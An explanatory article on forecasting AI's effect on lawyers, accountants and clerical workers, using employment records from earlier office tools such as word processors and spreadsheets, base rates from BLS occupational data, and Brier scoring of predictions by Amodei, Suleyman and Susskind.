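# Forecasting AI's effect on professions from the record of word processors, spreadsheets, legal databases and e-filing

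## The forecasting problem and the four earlier tools

Forecasters who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to displace lawyers, accountants and other professionals can test that claim against the record of four earlier tools. Between the 1960s and the early 2000s, professional offices adopted the word processor, the spreadsheet, the searchable legal database and e-filing (the electronic submission of court documents and tax returns). Each tool took over work done by hand, and people at the time had views about whose jobs would change. Employment counts, wage series and court statistics, most of them American, show how long the changes took and how far labor savings led to job losses, though they cannot settle what AI will do.

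### What people predict for AI

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He had law and finance in mind, among other fields, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which published the interview. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, predicted faster change. Speaking of people who work at a computer, such as lawyers and accountants, he told the Financial Times that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, which means between February and August 2027. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes his statement in full.

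In The Times of 27 March 2025, Richard Susskind, a British author on law and technology, wrote that if the leaders of most AI companies are right about the speed of technological advance, "there will be little work ...". Because his forecast depends on that condition, it partly restates forecasts like Amodei's and is not independent support for them. The legal publisher LexisNexis, which sells AI tools to lawyers, replied the same day in *Legal AI won't replace you. Poor judgement will* (2025), dismissing the idea as "mostly nonsense".

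Amodei's position has since changed more than once, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained…*. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he took a milder view, in which workers whose jobs are 90 percent automated spread their work over the remaining tenth. In June he warned that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. In July Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment.

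The opposing view is that AI will spread much as earlier technologies did. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They argue that invention (new AI methods), innovation (products built on those methods) and adoption (the decision to use them) happen at different speeds. Large economic effects depend on the slowest of these, and they expect those effects to take decades. This is their median outcome, and they attach no probabilities to it.

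This view also doesn't depend on AI staying weak. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative, but think the speed of human and organizational change will set the pace. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, apply the argument to law and find three obstacles to cheaper services. Unauthorized practice rules, which bar unlicensed people and firms from providing legal services, may keep AI tools from consumers. If AI makes the lawyers on both sides of a lawsuit more productive, both may do more work to reach the same result. Judges and clients also still need time to read and decide.

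Much of the disagreement is about whether a machine's ability to do a task will change the number of people employed. The earlier tools are useful because we can already see whether they changed employment.

### The four tools

The word processor stored typed text so that a typist could correct a page without retyping it. Ulrich Steinhilper, a German employee of IBM, put the idea into the company's suggestion box in the 1950s and got 25 Deutsche Marks for it, according to the BBC's *How the computer changed the office forever*. In 1964 IBM brought out a typewriter connected to a magnetic-tape recorder. It had no screen, and a cassette held about 25 kilobytes of text. The term "word processing" arrived in American offices in 1970 and at first meant a scheme for reorganizing typists, as Haigh (2006) recounts in *Remembering the Office of the Future*, but it soon came to mean editing text on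 a computer. The word processor most directly affected the work of typists and secretaries, but EDP Analyzer (1977), a periodical for data-processing managers, described a revolution that promised dramatic effects on secretaries, their managers and "all white collar workers".

Other forecasters were more cautious. The Butler Cox Foundation, a British research group, observed in 1977 that equipment suppliers dwelt on secretaries' productivity, although word processing was only one part of office automation. A 1981 Government of Canada publication judged the economic pay-off from the new machines "at best marginal" because they cost so much, and expected the real gain to come among managers and professionals. In 1986 a panel of the US National Research Council published *Computer Chips and Paper Clips*, a study of women's office work. The panel expected clerical employment to grow more slowly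 over the next ten years, but foresaw no change large enough to require a fundamentally different employment policy for women. It acknowledged considerable uncertainty and added stronger proposals in case it was wrong.

The spreadsheet reached personal computers in 1979 with VisiCalc, which Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston created for the Apple II. Lotus 1-2-3 followed in 1983 and Microsoft Excel in 1985. A spreadsheet holds numbers and formulas in a grid and recalculates every dependent figure when one entry changes, work that bookkeepers, accountants and financial analysts had done with pencils and adding machines. Nick Abrahams, a technology lawyer, wrote in the Law Gazette in 2025 that people in the 1980s said Excel would reduce the number of accountants. This is weak evidence of what people expected, because Abrahams names no forecaster, was writing some forty years later, and co-founded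 an online legal service that benefits from the reassuring version of the story.

Legal databases let a lawyer search the text of statutes and court decisions by typing words into a terminal. Lexis, the predecessor of LexisNexis, opened to subscribers in 1973, and West Publishing launched its rival Westlaw in 1975. Before that, legal research meant using printed case reports, subject digests and citation indexes, and junior lawyers and law librarians did most of it. The databases appealed to lawyers because a search might take minutes instead of an afternoon, though faster research did not necessarily mean that clients would pay for fewer hours.

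E-filing came last and changed how documents were handled more than what they contained. The US Internal Revenue Service first accepted electronic tax returns in a 1986 pilot and opened the system nationwide in 1990. The federal court for the Northern District of Ohio began taking filings over the internet in 1996 to cope with many asbestos cases, and a national system spread through the bankruptcy courts from 2001 and the other trial courts from 2002. E-filing affected court clerks, legal secretaries, messengers, tax preparers and the government staff who keyed in paper returns. Officials hoped for less paper and less retyping, and in 1998 Congress set a target of having 80 percent of federal returns filed electronically by 2007.

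### Tasks, occupations and professions

Suleyman spoke of tasks, but Angelo's (2026) Fortune report on the interview, *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, ran under a headline about "all white-collar work" disappearing, which is a far bigger claim. A task is a unit of work, such as checking a citation or reconciling a bank statement. An occupation is a job category made of many tasks. A profession is an occupation in which training and rules govern who may enter and how members must behave. Lawyers and licensed accountants belong to professions in this sense, but typists and bookkeepers do not.

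The distinction matters to a forecaster because automating a task reduces the hours of work in an occupation without necessarily eliminating the occupation. Suppose that document review takes up a fifth of a lawyer's time and a machine does all of it. Work that took the lawyer 100 hours now takes 80, so output per hour rises by 25 percent (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). That figure alone can't be used to predict how many lawyers there will be. For the same reason, AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, is not a forecast of job loss. In a profession, a rule may also require a licensed person to sign off on work that a machine has done.

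Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity, also called multifactor productivity, is output per unit of all measured inputs combined, including equipment and software. A tool can raise labor productivity a lot and total factor productivity very little. In a hypothetical typing office, new machines raise output per hour by 10 percent, but equipment per hour rises by 20 percent. If equipment makes up 30 percent of costs, about 6 points of the gain (0.3 × 20) come from having more equipment, and total factor productivity rises by only about 4 percent. The Canadian complaint of 1981 was similar: the machines saved labor, but their cost offset the saving.

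Both measures require a count of output, which is hard to define for professional work. American merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 single-spaced pages between 1996 and 2016, according to figures that Curl and colleagues take from the legal scholar John Coates. If output is counted in pages, lawyers produced far more per deal. A count of deals would leave out any benefit from the added length, and Coates believes the extra pages protect clients from real risks.

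### Reference classes and base rates

A forecaster needs past cases to estimate how often a tool eliminates an occupation's jobs. The reference class is the set of past cases the forecaster treats as comparable to the current one, and the base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. In an invented example, if 20 occupations adopted a new office tool and 4 of them lost half their workers within a decade, the base rate for that outcome would be 20 percent. A forecaster would start from that rate for lawyers, then adjust it up or down for the ways lawyers and AI differ from the past cases.

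The forecaster has to choose the class of cases before looking at how they came out, because it is easy to bias the choice, even unintentionally. To reassure lawyers, Abrahams cites accountants, whose numbers grew after Excel, and radiologists, whose US numbers have grown by 1.4 percent a year since the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that they would be obsolete within five years. These cases are useful, but a list of occupations picked because they survived will always show a 100 percent survival rate. Someone with the opposite aim could compile an equally impressive list of occupations that did not survive.

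A more basic objection is that no class of past tools includes anything like AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. If that is right, forecasters can still start with a base rate from office tools, but they should be quicker to move away from it.

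### From productivity to employment

When workers become more productive, the effect on employment depends on how much more of their work clients buy. Three quantities are enough for a first estimate. Let g be the rise in labor productivity, measured in natural logarithms so that successive percentage changes add up. Let f be the pass-through, the share of the cost saving that reaches clients as a lower price. Let e be the demand elasticity, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent.

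Employment is output divided by output per worker, so in logarithms the change in employment equals the change in output minus g, if hours per worker stay the same. With wages fixed and labor as the only cost, the cost of a unit of work falls by g. The price then falls by f × g, and clients buy e × f × g more. Subtract g, and the change in employment is about

(e × f − 1) × g.

If firms pass on all of the 25 percent gain from the document-review example, f is 1. The logarithm of 1.25 is 0.223. At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula gives −0.112, a fall in employment of about 11 percent. For the same tool at an elasticity of 1.5, it gives +0.112, a rise of about 12 percent.

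Employment holds steady when e × f equals 1, so pass-through matters as much as demand. If the elasticity stays at 1.5 but firms pass on only half the saving, employment falls by about 5 percent instead of rising by 12 percent. If they pass on none of it, employment falls by 20 percent, however much more clients would have bought at a lower price. A law firm that bills by the hour can avoid passing a saving on to its clients by raising its rates or finding more work to do on each case.

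The formula also makes explicit an assumption in Amodei's milder version, that demand would grow as much as productivity. A worker who hands 90 percent of the job to a machine and spends the whole day on the remaining tenth produces ten times as much. For everyone to stay employed, clients must buy ten times as much, which requires an elasticity of 1 with full pass-through. At 0.5, employment would fall by 68 percent, though an estimate that applies a single elasticity to so large a drop in price is not very reliable.

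This calculation leaves out several factors. Demand can grow for reasons unrelated to price, and a forecaster has to add that growth separately. Abrahams points out, for example, that privacy law was hardly a field ten years ago and now occupies many lawyers. Work can also move between occupations. When managers type letters that secretaries would once have typed, the number of letters can grow without adding secretaries. Finally, where labor is only part of the cost, or the tool itself is expensive, the price falls by less than g even if the firm passes on all its savings, so f must be lower.

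The value of g is uncertain because measured productivity has often lagged well behind the spread of office machines. There are three main explanations. The first is cost disease, in which services whose productivity grows slowly become relatively more expensive because their wages keep up with productivity elsewhere, so a growing share of spending goes to the activities that tools improve least. The second is that a tool raises productivity only after firms make complementary investments in retraining, redesigned work and new procedures. The third is that established firms and professional bodies control how a service reaches its buyers, and they may earn more by retaining a saving, or by keeping out cheaper rivals, than by passing the saving on.

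## Stating a prediction so it can be checked, and finding its starting rate

A checkable prediction names an occupation, a country, an outcome, a threshold, a date and a data source. Susskind, Amodei and Suleyman all give dates, but checking Susskind's prediction in 2035 will also require knowing which country he meant, how little "little work" is, and which data to use. A prediction also needs a probability, because "could" is compatible with any outcome. To choose that probability, a forecaster needs a starting rate, and Michael Handel's 2022 study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency that counts American jobs, supplies a usable one.

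### Two predictions rewritten

Susskind's sentence appeared in a British newspaper and names no country. Its most ambiguous word is "traditional". If 800,000 Americans still practice law in 2035 but spend their days supervising AI, Susskind could fairly say that traditional lawyers are gone, and counting lawyers would not settle the question. Any rewrite of the claim has to choose one meaning, and the version in the table below is about how many lawyers have jobs. It requires that number to fall by half, which is generous to Susskind because "little work left" suggests a much larger fall.

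The prediction must also keep Susskind's condition. If AI progresses more slowly than company leaders expect, the prediction lapses and should not be marked wrong. Such details are easily lost when a prediction is repeated, so a forecaster should work from the original wording. Curl and colleagues cite Susskind for the view that AI could "replace traditional lawyers by 2035", repeating the article's headline but not the condition. In *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, Mousicos (2026) changed Amodei's figure from half of entry-level white-collar jobs to "all white-collar jobs".

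Amodei made two predictions in one sentence. The one about unemployment can be checked almost as written, but the one about entry-level jobs needs a lot of rewriting, because US occupational codes sort people mainly by the kind of work they do, and a first-year associate has the same code as a senior lawyer. Age is a rough substitute for seniority. Axios listed the fields concerned as technology, finance, law and consulting.

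| | Susskind, lawyers | Amodei, unemployment | Amodei, entry-level jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Lawyers | The whole labor force | Workers aged 22 to 25 in computer, business, financial and legal occupations |
| Country | United States | United States | United States |
| Outcome | Number employed | Unemployment rate | Number employed |
| Threshold | At least 50 percent below May 2025 | 10 percent or more in any month | At least 50 percent below the year to May 2025 |
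| Date | May 2035 | By May 2030 | Year to May 2030 |
| Data source | BLS survey of employers | Monthly US household survey | Monthly US household survey, averaged over 12 months |
| Condition | AI progress matches what AI company leaders expected in 2025 | None | None |

A British version of the first claim, for example, could use the Solicitors Regulation Authority's count of practising solicitors in England and Wales. The condition in the last row is still too loose. It should name a test that AI systems must pass and the year by which they must pass it. Amodei's claims stay open until May 2030, so the 4.2 percent unemployment rate that Lichtenberg reports for June 2026 doesn't settle them.

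Suleyman's prediction is harder to put in a form that can be checked, because employment figures can't test a claim about tasks. One test could use O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. In August 2027, someone could check whether AI, without human help, can do more than half of the tasks the catalogue lists for lawyers and accountants. Peter McCrory of Anthropic, who has used O*NET for a related question, found no occupation in which Claude handled every task, according to Lichtenberg. That doesn't refute Suleyman, who said "most" tasks and was not speaking only of Claude.

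Mousicos reports that in June 2026 Suleyman said he expected AI to help white-collar workers with their tasks instead of replacing their roles. This is consistent with his February claim about tasks. The record should keep the February wording and list the June statement as a separate forecast, whether it counts as a clarification or a retreat. In May 2026 Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and that his "intuitions were just off". Nobody can work out how far off they were without a recorded number and date for what he had expected.

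### What each outcome would miss

The number of jobs is the obvious outcome to predict because long data series exist for it, but it doesn't measure hours or pay, and it is slow to fall. As Handel points out, firms often shrink by not replacing people who leave. An occupation can therefore be closed to newcomers for years before its total falls much.

Entry-level hiring should show that sooner. By McCrory's account, as of mid-2026 unemployment among American workers in the most exposed jobs had not worsened relative to others, but hiring of young people into those jobs had softened over the previous year. A forecast of weaker hiring of the young would therefore have been right so far, while a forecast of rising unemployment would not. But hiring also drops in ordinary slowdowns, so a fall in it is weak evidence about the cause.

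Average pay can rise because a firm cuts junior staff, even if nobody gets a raise. Suppose a firm has ten juniors on $100,000 and ten seniors on $300,000, for an average of $200,000. If it lets five juniors go, the average rises to about $233,000. A claim about changes in pay should therefore cover people at the same level of experience.

A forecast about legal prices can be checked only if it specifies what is being priced. Curl and colleagues separate the inputs to legal work (hours, staff, software) from its outputs (contracts, motions, briefs) and from the outcomes clients want, such as a settled dispute. Each has its own price, and these prices can move differently. The median partner at a large American firm charged $1,050 an hour in 2024, 5.1 percent more than the year before, but the hourly rate can rise while the bill for a given matter falls. The price of a drafted motion can also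 fall sharply while the cost of winning a lawsuit stays the same. For a forecast about prices, a simple will is a better test than a lawsuit, since no opponent can respond by doing more work.

Hours come closest to measuring displaced work, but law firms mostly record billable ones. Curl and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Clio, a legal software company, of 40,000 customers. Lawyers in the study did 2.3 hours of billable work in an eight-hour day and collected payment for 1.6. They spent the non-billable time on administration and finding clients, and AI could take over much of that work without reducing billable hours.

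### False trends from data series and codes

Even a well-chosen outcome can produce a trend that never happened. BLS publishes two sets of occupational counts that look alike. Its employer survey, the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, leaves out the self-employed, while its Employment Projections series adds them. For lawyers the gap is huge. The projections series has 759,200 lawyers in 2008 and the employer survey has 556,800 in 2009, so anyone who joined the two would conclude that more than a quarter of American lawyers had vanished in a year. Joining them the other way, from the survey in 1999 to the projections series in 2018, gives growth of 77 percent. Within a single series, the number of lawyers grew by 19.9 percent from 1999 to 2009 and by 8.5 percent from 2008 to 2018. (Handel's text gives 13.0 percent for the earlier decade, but his table shows that this was a projection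 for the later one.)

Employment counts for seasonal work depend on when they are taken. The US tax preparation industry employed 166,502 people in February 2019 but averaged 96,719 over the year. The employer survey collects its data in May and November, so it misses the peak.

Changes in the codes are harder to spot. The government revised its occupational classification substantially for data from 2010 and again for data from 2019. When a revision splits an occupation or moves some of its workers elsewhere, the old title appears to shrink even if no one has changed jobs. Handel's figures for computer work contain a likely example. Three older codes for systems and network specialists covered 1.64 million jobs in 2018. The five titles that replaced them in 2019 covered 1.49 million, 9 percent fewer. Computer jobs as a whole grew by 3 percent that year, so the most plausible explanation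 is that some of these workers were reclassified under titles outside those five.

An occupational code can also mislead by being too broad. Some estimates of the jobs at risk from self-driving trucks use a code that covers three million driving and sales jobs, although the detailed code for heavy trucks covers only 1.7 million. A forecaster should write down the exact code and the year of its definition, and decide in advance which successor codes to add together after a revision. If no consistent count is possible, the fair course is to cancel the question.

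### How often occupations shrink

Handel calculated the growth rate per decade for each of the 669 occupations that can be compared in the employer survey from 1999 to 2018. In the main results below, "large" occupations are the 104 that had more than 250,000 jobs in 1999.

| Change per decade, 1999–2018 | Percent of occupations | Percent of all jobs | Percent of jobs in large occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
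| Fell by 25 percent or more | 15.1 | 9.0 | 4.9 (see below) |
| Stayed within 10 percent | 30.9 | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| Stayed within 20 percent | 51.7 | 67.8 | 74.5 |
| Stayed within 30 percent | 69.3 | 83.0 | 87.5 |
| Fell by 50 percent or more | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Grew by 50 percent or more | 8.2 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

About one occupation in seven shrank by a quarter or more per decade. These 101 occupations were smaller than average, so they held only 9 percent of jobs in 1999.

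The 4.9 percent printed for large occupations can't be right. In Handel's finer breakdown, occupations that fell by 30 percent or more account for 5.8 percent of jobs in the large group, and those that fell by 20 percent or more account for 9.1 percent. The figure for a fall of 25 percent or more has to lie between these two, so a forecaster should use 6 to 9 percent.

If the number of jobs falls 25 percent per decade, 0.75 of them remain after ten years and 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 after twenty. The total fall is about 44 percent rather than 50 because the second 25 percent fall applies to fewer jobs. Handel chose this rate because it roughly matches the pace implied by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's well-known estimate that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk.

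The same arithmetic converts claims with different deadlines to one scale. In Amodei's version, half of entry-level jobs disappear in five years. At the same rate, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of them would remain after ten, a fall of 75 percent per decade. Only 21 of the 669 occupations fell by even 50 percent per decade. The comparison is loose because entry-level jobs are only part of many occupations and may well swing more than whole occupations do, but a fall that fast across many fields at once would be far outside this record.

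The 15 percent probably includes occupations that shrank only because the codes changed. Handel removed those from a separate list of the occupations that shrank most, leaving 81 occupations, or 12 percent, that lost more than 45 percent of their jobs over the 19 years. That cutoff is slightly stricter than 25 percent per decade, so the true rate is probably between 12 and 15 percent.

Slower employment growth, by contrast, would raise the starting rate. Total employment grew by 8.6 percent per decade in Handel's period, but BLS projected only 3.7 percent for 2019 to 2029. If every occupation's growth slowed in proportion, the unadjusted 15 percent would rise to between 15 and 19 percent, even with no effect from AI.

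The rate also counts declines in employment whatever their cause. BLS attributes most of the decline in telemarketers to "do not call" registries and caller ID, and much of the decline in computer programmers to offshoring. The rate is therefore a reasonable starting point for predicting that an occupation will shrink, but too high for predicting that technology will be the cause.

### Choosing the reference class

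All 669 occupations make the safest class to start with, because nobody picked them for their outcomes. But 338 of them had fewer than 50,000 jobs, and employment swings more in small occupations. Lawyers had 464,300 jobs in the 1999 employer survey, so the large occupations are a closer match. Among those, employment almost never fell by half per decade. The 0.3 percent in the table seems to be a single occupation, word processors and typists, which went from 271,310 jobs to 53,130. One case in 104 is about 1 percent, and the rate for all occupations is 3 percent, so the rewritten Susskind claim starts at 1 to 3 percent before any adjustment for what is special about AI. Because the claim applies only if AI advances very fast, a forecaster has good reason to go higher.

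Someone who thinks AI will do to professionals what computers did to clerks would choose routine office work as the reference class. Between 1999 and 2018, the number of data entry keyers fell by 66 percent, file clerks by 59 percent and switchboard operators by 71 percent. Twelve of the 30 occupations on Handel's list of the largest losses belong to the government's group for office and administrative support. These cases can't supply a base rate because they come from a list of occupations chosen for their large losses. A proper rate would need every occupation in the group, including those that grew, such as customer service representatives, whose numbers rose by 32 percent between 2008 and 2018.

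There are very few licensed professions to compare with lawyers and accountants, although they look like the natural class. Those in Handel's study are there mostly because writers on automation had named them. The number of lawyers grew in both decades, 1999 to 2009 and 2008 to 2018. The number of surgeons fell by 8 percent in the first and 30 percent in the second, for reasons that Handel thinks probably had nothing to do with robots. A license evidently doesn't guarantee growth, but there are too few cases to tell how much protection it gives. A sensible forecast takes its starting rate from the large occupations and adjusts it modestly downward for licensing.

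Forecasters often skip these steps and argue from a famous case. Handel collected 27 occupations that well-known works on automation had used as examples. Together they grew by 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, compared with 6.6 percent for all occupations. The writers had picked jobs that a machine seemed able to do, but that was a poor guide to which jobs would disappear.

Well-known examples of professions that survived are no better. The number of radiologists in patient care grew from 28,444 in 2000 to 37,068 in 2019, which reassures people, but their share of American physicians fell from 4.50 percent in 2009 to 4.26 percent in 2019. Whether the number or the share matters depends on the claim. The end date can also reverse the conclusion. Cash machines didn't eliminate bank tellers at first, so a forecaster who stopped counting early would have concluded that the profession survived.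 But teller employment fell sharply over two decades, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*.

### Scoring the forecast

Once a forecast has a probability and an outcome, the Brier score measures how far apart they are. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. Its common form for yes-or-no questions is the average of (p − o)² over all the forecasts, where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25.

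In an invented example, three of 20 occupations shrink by a quarter within a decade. A forecaster who knows only the base rate says 15 percent for each. The squared error is 0.85² = 0.7225 for each of the three that shrink and 0.15² = 0.0225 for each of the other 17, which gives an average score of about 0.13, where lower is better. An alarmed forecaster who says 60 percent for each scores 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 from saying 50 percent for each. A third forecaster, who has studied the occupations, says 50 percent for four of them, including the three that shrink, and 5 percent for the rest, and scores about 0.05. The test of whether knowledge about AI or law adds anything is whether a forecaster who has it scores better than the base rate.

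The score also rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecaster who says p can expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The slope of this with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, at p = q. Moving the forecast away from q to sound more dramatic or more cautious makes the score worse on average.

Amodei's "could" can't be scored because it gives no probability. If unemployment never reached 10 percent, he would score 0.04 if he had meant a 20 percent chance and 0.36 if he had meant 60 percent.

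One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, especially when the event is rare. If the number of lawyers does not halve by 2035, a forecast of 1 percent scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 3 percent scores 0.0009, a difference too small to show which forecaster is better. Forecasts of smaller, earlier declines provide more evidence. Someone who believes the 2035 claim should also be willing to give a probability that the number of American lawyers will be 10 percent below its 2025 level by 2029, and 25 percent below by 2032.

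## Word processors and spreadsheets: what happened to typists, secretaries, bookkeepers and accountants

Typists seem to be the only large occupation in Handel's data that shrank by more than half per decade, so they are a good first case to study for anyone who expects AI to eliminate most of a profession's jobs. But machines that could store and correct text went on sale in 1964, and offices kept adding secretaries for at least the next twenty years.

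### What the word processor removed

To produce a business letter in 1960, the author dictated it to a stenographer, who took it down in shorthand. Someone typed a draft, the author marked changes, and a typist typed the page again. Copying, filing and mailing followed. Dictation needed a specialist because people speak much faster than they write. In Forked Lightning's *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work*, the economist David Deming puts ordinary speech at about 150 words a minute, good shorthand at 100 or more, and longhand at 30.

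Word processors let typists revise a document without retyping all of it. Suppose a typist working at 60 words a minute types a 3,000-word report, which takes 50 minutes, and the author then revises it three times. If each revision means retyping the whole report, the typing takes 200 minutes in all. With a word processor, the typist enters only the changes. If a tenth of the words change each time, each revision takes 5 minutes and the total falls by about two-thirds, to 65 minutes. Typing errors also became easier to correct, because one wrong key no longer spoiled a page.

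Shorthand, by contrast, declined because recording machines let authors dictate without a stenographer present and have a typist work from the recording later. Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, converted decades of census counts to one set of occupational definitions and found 429,424 stenographers in 1950, 136,197 in 1970 and 91,593 in 1980. Two-thirds of the 1950 jobs had therefore gone by 1970, the year the term "word processing" reached American offices. In the book-length version of their study, Hunt and Hunt judged that offices were doing more dictation than ever, but the people who typed from recordings in word processing centers no longer had the title of stenographer.

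Somebody still had to compose, enter, send and file the text. At first, typists and secretaries entered it. Once the people who wrote documents had their own computers, many did their own typing, and firms no longer needed typing pools, the groups of typists that executives shared. Deming describes secretaries turning to scheduling, meetings and personal assistance, until shared electronic calendars took over some of that work.

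### Cheap revision and extra drafts

Saving labor on each draft may not reduce the total work if authors respond by asking for more drafts. Hunt and Hunt were sure that authors did, writing that anyone who knows word processors finds it "irresistible to make that one last revision". They thought the extra work could outweigh the labor saved. They had no count of drafts to support either claim, and they acknowledged that nobody could measure an office's output properly. The growing length of American merger agreements loosely fits their argument, but it is not evidence of extra drafts, and it came long after law firms had stopped using typewriters.

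In the typing example, at 5 minutes a revision, the author would have to revise the report 30 times to keep the typist as busy as before. But the author also has to reread every version. If that takes 12 minutes, the original three revisions took 200 minutes of typing and 36 of reading, a total of 236. If the author makes ten revisions because each is now quicker, the typist spends 100 minutes and the author 120, a total of 220. Total work has hardly changed, but the typist's time has halved and the author's has more than tripled. Extra drafts could therefore explain why offices benefited so little from the machines, even if those drafts saved few typists' jobs.

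### Typists and secretaries since 1970

Hunt and Hunt give two series, one from the census and one from the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey. The figures below are in thousands.

| | Census 1970 | Census 1980 | Survey 1972 | Survey 1980 | Survey 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries | 2,876 | 4,058 | 2,964 | 3,944 | 3,847 |
| Typists | 1,042 | 800 | 1,025 | 1,043 | 942 |
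| Stenographers | 136 | 92 | 125 | 66 | 66 |
| Bookkeepers | 1,633 | 1,804 | 1,592 | 1,942 | 1,968 |
| All clerical workers | 13,856 | 19,119 | 14,329 | 18,473 | 18,466 |

The census count of typists almost doubled in the 1960s, then fell by 23 percent in the 1970s. The household survey count fluctuated between 995,000 and 1.06 million from 1972 to 1981, with no clear trend, then dropped to 942,000 in 1982. Hunt and Hunt thought that this drop apparently reflected a reclassification of word processor operators. The two sources differ by about 243,000 typists for 1980, which is as large as the whole decline in the census. The 1980 census gives a third figure, about 701,000, under its new definitions. A forecaster can't be confident that typists had begun to disappear by 1980, much less that the word processor was responsible.

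The machines were also less common than the publicity suggested. Hunt and Hunt cite a 1983 Honeywell survey of 1,264 secretaries at information-intensive workplaces with at least 100 employees. Fewer than half had a word processor, memory typewriter or personal computer anywhere in their part of the office, and fewer than a quarter had one at their own desk. Cost was one obstacle. According to International Data Corporation, a market research firm, five years of direct labor savings usually covered no more than half the cost of installing an office system, not counting training.

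According to the census, the number of secretaries grew by 41 percent between 1970 and 1980, to just over 4 million. It dipped in the recession of 1981–82, then grew again, more slowly, through 1984.

The later figures are very different. The number of secretaries and administrative assistants fell from about 3.5 million in 2004 to 2.1 million in 2024, according to household survey data in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 265,000 legal secretaries in May 2005 (*Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005*) and 160,950 in May 2020. It counted 41,930 typists in May 2021. The last column below converts each decline to a rate per decade, the scale Handel used.

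| | Source | First count | Last count | Total change | Per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word processors and typists | Employer survey | 271,310 (1999) | 41,930 (2021) | −85% | −57% |
| Legal secretaries | Employer survey | 265,000 (2005) | 160,950 (2020) | −39% | −28% |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | Household survey | 3.5 million (2004) | 2.1 million (2024) | −40% | −23% |

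Both revisions of the occupational codes fall within these periods, so some of the decline may reflect changed job titles rather than lost jobs. This is less likely for legal secretaries, because their official title had widened by 2020 to include legal administrative assistants. In a separate count from the household survey, which the St. Louis Federal Reserve publishes as FRED's *Employed full time* series, the number of full-time typists fell 35 percent, from 282,000 in 2000 to 183,000 in 2006, with no change of source.

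O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* gives 156,300 jobs for legal secretaries in 2024 and a projected 147,300 in 2034. These figures come from the projections series, so they can't be combined with the counts in the table, but the projected fall of 6 percent over ten years is much slower than the recent decline. Medical secretaries are the exception, with employment projected to grow 4 percent by 2034. They use much the same software as other secretaries but work in an expanding industry.

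### Why clerical jobs grew while the machines spread

Industry growth had also protected clerical workers in the 1970s. Between 1972 and 1982 the number of American clerical workers rose by 4.12 million, or 28.8 percent. Hunt and Hunt divided this increase into three parts. The first is the number of jobs clerical work would have gained by growing at the same rate as total employment. The second, the industry mix, is the extra gain from clerical workers being concentrated in industries that grew faster than average. The third comes from changes in staffing ratios, the share of each industry's workers who are clerical. These ratios should fall if office machines replace clerks.

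For a single industry, the sum is

G × C + (Gᵢ − G) × C + (s₁ − s₀) × E,

where C is the number of clerical jobs at the start, G is the growth of total employment, Gᵢ is the growth of the industry, s₀ and s₁ are the staffing ratios at the start and end, and E is the industry's employment at the end. Finance had 2.007 million clerical workers in 1972. Growing with the economy, at 21.1 percent, would have added 424,000. The faster growth of finance itself added another 457,000. But clerical workers fell from about 46 percent of the industry's workforce to 44 percent, which took away 138,000. The net gain was 743,000.

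Across all industries, economic growth accounts for 3.03 million of the new clerical jobs, industry mix for 0.63 million and staffing ratios for 0.47 million. The gain from staffing ratios is surprising, since it means that the average industry was using slightly more clerical workers for its size after a decade of office computers.

The machines may still have saved labor. 1982 was a year of deep recession, when factories lay off production workers first, which raises the clerical share even if no clerks are hired. The calculation also covers all clerical workers, including cashiers and teachers' aides, so it can hide a decline among typists. In finance, which Hunt and Hunt considered the heaviest user of office automation, the ratio fell. Falling ratios also reduced clerical jobs in utilities, wholesale trade and public administration, where the loss was 153,000. The safest reading is that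 automation had started to replace clerks where firms used it most, but growth more than made up for the loss.

In the same table, professional and technical jobs grew by 46.9 percent over the decade and managers' jobs by 42.2 percent. Rising staffing ratios alone added 17.8 percent to professional and technical jobs and 18 percent to managers' jobs, compared with 3.3 percent for clerical jobs. Offices were already employing more professionals per clerk before most offices had personal computers.

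### What software did to office support jobs

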